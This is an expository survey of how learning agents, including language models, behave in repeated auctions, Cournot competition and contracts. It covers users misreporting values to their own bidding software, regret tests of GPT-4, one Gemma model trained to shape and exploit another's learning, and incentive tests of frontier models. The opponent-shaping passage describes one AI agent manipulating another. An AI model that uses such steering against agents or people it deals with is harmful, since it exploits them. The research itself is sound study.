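An agent that can choose its own learning algorithm can protect itself, but many people leave their decisions to software that someone else wrote. Researchers can prove how simple bidding software will play and what its user should tell it. Language models are harder to analyse, and most experiments with them only partly match the theory.

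### Telling the truth to one's own bidding software

An advertiser typically enters the value of a click, and a learning agent then bids for the advertiser in a long series of auctions. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether the advertiser should enter the true value. In their model, each advertiser reports a value once, at the start, and only the agents play after that.

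In a second-price auction, a person who bids directly can do no better than bid the item's true value. A person who bids through a learning agent can sometimes gain by reporting a false value to the agent. Suppose the item is worth 0.4 to one user and 0.5 to another, and each user has an agent that runs multiplicative weights and never bids more than the reported value. If both users are honest, the first agent loses almost every auction and its user gets almost nothing. If the first user instead reports a value of 1, that agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. In simulations it pays about 0.27 on average, so its user gains about 0.13 per auction.

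The price is low because the second agent stops learning. Once it loses every auction, all its bids earn 0, and multiplicative weights no longer changes their probabilities. Its bids therefore stay spread between 0 and 0.5. An even spread would average 0.25, and the actual average is a little higher because high bids won some of the earliest auctions. If the first user exaggerates more, this early phase is shorter and the price is even lower. The lie hurts the first user if the second user reports a value of about 0.8 or more, because the average price then exceeds 0.4.

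Kolumbus and Nisan prove that when two such agents compete, the one with the higher reported value wins in the long run and pays, on average, less than the other's reported value. The outcome depends on the details of the algorithm. Kolumbus and Nisan cite an earlier result that the agents do learn to bid their full values if both first try all bids evenly for long enough.

First-price auctions reverse the result. The winner pays its own bid, so it tries to bid less, and the losing agent's higher bids then start to win and earn a higher average payoff. If both agents are mean-based and their bids settle into a long-run pattern, the agent with the higher value wins almost always and pays about the other's value. To the users this looks like a second-price auction, so neither gains by lying. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that with multiplicative weights the result holds without assuming that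 bids settle down.

Low regret alone would not be enough to protect the seller. Suppose both values are 1 and the two agents always bid the same amount as each other, using 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Neither agent has any regret, yet the seller collects only about 0.46 per auction instead of almost 1. Mean-based agents can't settle into this pattern, because they eventually drop any bid if another bid does at least as well against every bid the rival still makes. Mean-based learning therefore protects a seller with fixed rules, even though it exposes buyers to a scheming seller.

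When two ad slots are for sale, users can again gain by lying. Consider a first-price auction where the second slot brings half as many clicks as the first and both users value a click at 1. If the users are honest, the seller gets 31 per cent of the welfare. If each user chooses the best report given the other's, one exaggerates as much as possible, the other understates somewhat, and the seller's share falls to 11 per cent.

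### Becoming the leader through a false report

A companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), extends the question to other games. In its main example, two firms sell the same product, and each lets a no-regret agent decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and the true cost of each unit is 1/2. Each firm tells its agent what its costs are.

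| Reported costs (firm 1, firm 2) | Quantities | Price | Firm 1's true profit | Firm 2's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

In the second row, firm 1 understates its cost. Its agent produces too much for the true cost, and firm 2's agent learns to produce less. Firm 1's profit of 1/32 equals its Stackelberg value, the profit it would make by committing to a quantity of 1/4 in advance. By misinforming its own agent, firm 1 becomes the principal. But firm 2 can do the same. The third row shows the equilibrium when both firms choose what to report. Both firms earn less, and their customers pay less, than if both reported honestly.

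Kolumbus and Nisan prove a more general version for games in which one player has a dominant action. If that player would gain by committing to a strategy first, its user gains by misreporting the payoffs, provided the misreport can be large enough. Conitzer's game from the first section is an example. If both users are honest, the agents settle on Up and Left, and each user gets 1. Suppose the first user claims that Down against Left pays 10 instead of 0. The only equilibrium is then for the first agent to play Up and Down with equal probability and the second to play Left with probability 0.1. The first user's true payoff averages 2.3, and it approaches the Stackelberg value of 2.5 as the claimed payoff grows. The second user's payoff falls to 0.5.

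When two players have opposed interests and two actions each, as in matching pennies, a user can often gain by being the only one to lie. But when both users choose their best reports, each gets what it would have got if both had been honest. Situations where nobody wants to lie are rare. For the two firms, this happens only if one would produce nothing anyway or both have zero costs.

In all these cases, a user steers the other agent with a single decision before play begins, whereas Braverman's seller changed its terms during the game. The size of these effects in real auctions is unclear. The data on advertisers' bids discussed earlier don't show which algorithms the software uses, and Kolumbus and Nisan expect the seller's losses to be smaller when many advertisers compete.

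### Three ways in which a language model can learn

A language model is a large neural network that continues a text. When it plays a repeated game, it can learn in three ways:

- **From the prompt.** The text it receives each round includes the history of play, while the network itself stays the same.
- **From stored memory.** The model writes notes or rules after some rounds, and later prompts include them.
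- **From further training.** A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal parameters, called weights, according to how well it played.

The difference matters to a principal because deleting the history erases what a model learned from its prompt but not the effects of training.

### What GPT-4 could and could not do

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-4 and other models of that time learn from the prompt. The basic test had two actions. Each round, the prompt listed the losses of both actions in all earlier rounds, and the model answered with a probability of choosing each action. The prompt contained no instruction to minimise regret.

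GPT-4's regret per round usually fell over time when the losses were random or followed a linear or wave-shaped trend. Its regret was sometimes lower than that of FTRL or Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. It also did well in six standard two-player games and in 100 random games with three or four players. When the models explained their choices, they tended to mention adding up or averaging past results and then randomising, which is roughly what those two algorithms do.

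Park and colleagues offer a theory of why this might happen. Suppose a model's training texts contain noisy observations of how good some options are, followed by the option that is actually best. Under suitable assumptions about the noise, a model that learns to predict the best option will behave like Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which is mean-based. A model that fitted the theory would therefore be susceptible to the plans in the earlier sections.

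GPT-4 did not always behave like a mean-based agent. When the better action alternated from round to round, GPT-4 recognised the pattern and predicted the losses. A mean-based agent can't do this, because the two actions' running totals stay almost level. In another test, the losses alternated for a while before one action became permanently bad. GPT-4 did better than the best fixed action when its prompt included the full history, but its regret was much larger than FTRL's when the prompt gave only each action's total loss. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore influence how much the model relies on running totals, and so how useful a plan based on those totals might be.

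Two kinds of loss sequence defeated GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4 Turbo:

- In the noisy sequence, one action costs between 9 and 10 and the other costs 25/t in round t, or 10 if that is less. The actions swap roles every round.
- In the adaptive sequence, the action to which the model gives the higher probability costs 10, and the other costs nothing.

The adaptive sequence works like the opponent in Hartline's proof that a no-regret agent has to randomise. If the model always gives its preferred action a probability of 80 per cent, it loses 8 per round on average, while the better fixed action loses at most 5, so its regret is at least 3 per round. To avoid this, the model has to keep its probabilities close to even. In 20 repetitions of each test, the statistical checks could not rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

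### Training a network to have low regret

Park and colleagues then trained small Transformers, the type of network that most language models use, to minimise regret directly. The training procedure generates random loss sequences, measures the network's regret on them, and can give extra weight to the sequences where regret is highest. It needs no examples of correct decisions. The trained networks had about as little regret as FTRL on both sequences on which GPT-4 had done poorly. In repeated games, GPT-4 still had lower regret than the small networks, although it had not been trained this way.

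For a simplified one-layer network, Park and colleagues prove that the best solution to this training problem is FTRL with a squared penalty. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the analysis to networks that choose probabilities and finds that training can lead to smoothed fictitious play, which also responds smoothly to past totals. A planning principal can exploit these kinds of algorithms, so training a model for low regret could make it easier to steer. The 2026 paper also studies training for low swap regret, which is closer to what an agent needs for protection.

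Transformers are well suited to multiplicative weights in particular. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) show how a two-layer transformer can run this algorithm. The network stores the logarithm of each expert's weight, which rises by a fixed amount whenever the expert is right. Its attention mechanism exponentiates these values and scales them to add up to 1, which gives the algorithm's probabilities. This construction does not show that commercial models work this way.

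### Tests on newer models

Later experiments suggest that the tools around a model can matter as much as the model. Anand and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-14B, giving each a written note to carry from round to round. The notes could help the models adapt, but a small network trained to store its memory as numbers had less regret than either.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language model repeatedly chose which of two peers to give a task. In half of the runs, it ended up mostly using the worse peer.

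| Help given to the model | Runs that ended with the worse peer | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20.0 |
| The formula for UCB | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| UCB scores from a calculator | 0% | 9.9 |

Without a language model, the UCB algorithm had a regret of 9.8. The model could use the scores well but did not reliably compute them. A user who wants an agent with a known guarantee may therefore do better letting the model call a standard algorithm than describing the algorithm in the prompt.

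Stored rules can also help language models play better. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a system that reviews past moves in two-player zero-sum games and extracts rules for later play. The system beat a strong baseline without changing the model's weights.

The strongest recent results concern regret from a single decision, meaning the loss compared with the best decision. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 and several other models made perfect decisions on simple statistical inference problems when they could reason first. A model could have zero regret in this sense and still be open to steering over many rounds.

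*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) offers an alternative to the theory of Park and colleagues. It argues that reasoning models can infer the other player's strategy from the history of play and respond to what they expect that player to do next, and that under certain conditions their play eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium. It examines this idea with Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games. If the theory is right, running totals would not be enough to predict such an agent's play, and a principal would also have to account for the agent's beliefs.

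None of these newer studies tests the frontier models of late 2026 on the adaptive sequence on which GPT-4 failed, so GPT-4's failures are a poor guide to what today's models would do.

### Shaping another model's training

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), both players are copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. They learn through further training with proximal policy optimization, a standard method that makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than expected.

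One copy, the co-player, updates its weights after every episode of 20 rounds and treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. The other copy, the shaper, updates only after a trial of five episodes and tries to maximise its total payoff over the trial. It can therefore learn how its moves in one episode affect the co-player's behaviour in the next. The shaper's prompt also contains a count of all earlier outcomes in the trial, while the co-player is given only the last round.

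The experiments use five games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. A cooperative variant raises the shaper's payoff from mutual cooperation to 6. In Chicken, a player that goes straight while the other swerves gets 3, and the one that swerves gets 1. Each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if both go straight. The other two games are Matching Pennies and a Stag Hunt in which each player gets 4 if they hunt the stag together. The table gives average payoffs per round after training, with the Stackelberg value in the last column for comparison.

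| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Co-player | Shaper's Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4 |
| Cooperative Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1 |

In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the shaper gets roughly what it could have got by committing to one action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earns almost four times the Stackelberg value, although no plan can earn more than that value in the long run from a no-regret agent with only two actions. The agent could have secured at least 1 per round by always defecting, so its regret is at least 0.9 per round. The shaper is therefore exploiting a learner that lacks even the ordinary no-regret guarantee, as it also does in Matching Pennies.

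In the cooperative variant, the co-player also has high regret, because it would have earned more by defecting against the same moves. But it earns nearly three times as much as in the baseline. The regret calculation holds the shaper's moves fixed, so high regret can reflect either a mistake that lowers the co-player's payoff or cooperation that benefits both players.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave one of two ordinary learners a count of earlier outcomes in the current episode, but not the shaper's longer training horizon. This made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Matching Pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed player often got its preferred outcome, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers relabeled the other player's actions, which changed that player's initial behavior. So the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success. The experiments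 use one small model that answers with a single token, so they don't show how larger models would fare.

### Contracts with software agents

The experiment in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (August 2026) is closer to the contract problem. The agent has to answer batches of 16 questions. It chooses between a cheap language model and a more capable but more expensive one, and decides how many tokens (pieces of text) the model may use. The principal sees only how many answers are correct and pays the agent a share of their value.

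Both players are bandit algorithms, and the language models only answer the questions. The agent first trains for 2,000 episodes on randomly chosen shares. Its algorithm is then frozen, and the principal tries 21 possible shares over 3,000 episodes. The principal settles on a share that the paper describes as close to the theoretical optimum.

The agent's errors indicate how close the principal could get to its best payoff. For two Llama models on mathematics questions, the fitted curves imply that the agent should switch to the larger model when its share reaches 0.367. This is also the principal's best offer, and it leaves the principal about 45 points of accuracy after paying the agent. The trained agent switched only at 0.409. If the 21 shares are evenly spaced, the lowest one that gets this agent to use the larger model is 0.45, which leaves the principal about 40 points. If the agent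 uses the smaller model, the principal can keep at most about 37 points. For most pairs of models, the learned switching point was within 10 to 15 per cent of the predicted one.

The researchers also asked a stronger language model to make the agent's decisions. Its choice of model was broadly consistent with the theory, but its token budget was not.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests how frontier models themselves respond to incentives. A model can keep a reward of 0.35 or pay a cost k to discover a hazard that threatens another agent. If it pays, the team earns 1, of which the model gets a share α. Paying is therefore in its own interest when

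α > 0.35 + k.

At a cost of 0.10, for instance, the model should pay only if its share is above 0.45. Across nine costs, the share at which the model began to pay more often than not differed from this prediction by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol always paid when doing so would have gained it 0.05 and never paid when doing so would have lost it 0.05.

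Other results fit the formula less well. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where paying was against its own interest, and Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. Both models understood the payoffs perfectly. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put protecting the other agent first. A principal that planned only from the payoff table would misjudge such an agent, and might pay for work the agent would have done anyway.

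Promises made in a prompt may have little effect on language models. In 240 runs with two models, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found that incentive language in the prompt did not detectably change whether the models completed their tasks. A policy that matched computing resources to the task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost.

### The missing test of a free fall

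Most of these experiments do not test the steering of a mean-based learner.

| Experiment | Does the agent learn during the test? | Is the agent known to be mean-based? | Does another player try to steer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolumbus and Nisan, auctions | Yes | Yes | Yes, through one report at the start |
| Park and colleagues, GPT-4 | Yes, from the prompt | No | No, though one sequence reacts to its choices |
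| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Yes, through training | No | Yes |
| *Contracting for LLM Delegation* | No, it is frozen | No | No, the principal looks for the best fixed share |
| Malenfant, tests of incentives | No | No | No |

None of these studies tests a language model on a free-fall contract, which pays well at first and then stops paying. The frozen agent in the delegation study could not have been exploited this way, because it responds only to the current share.

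The three-action contract of Guruganesh and colleagues could be used as a simple test of whether a language model is mean-based. Once the pay stopped, a mean-based agent would keep making a moderate effort until almost the end, while an agent that responded to the current offer would stop working immediately. Researchers could run the test with the full history in the prompt, then with only the total payoff of each action. GPT-4's results suggest that a model would be more likely to keep working without pay if it saw only the totals.
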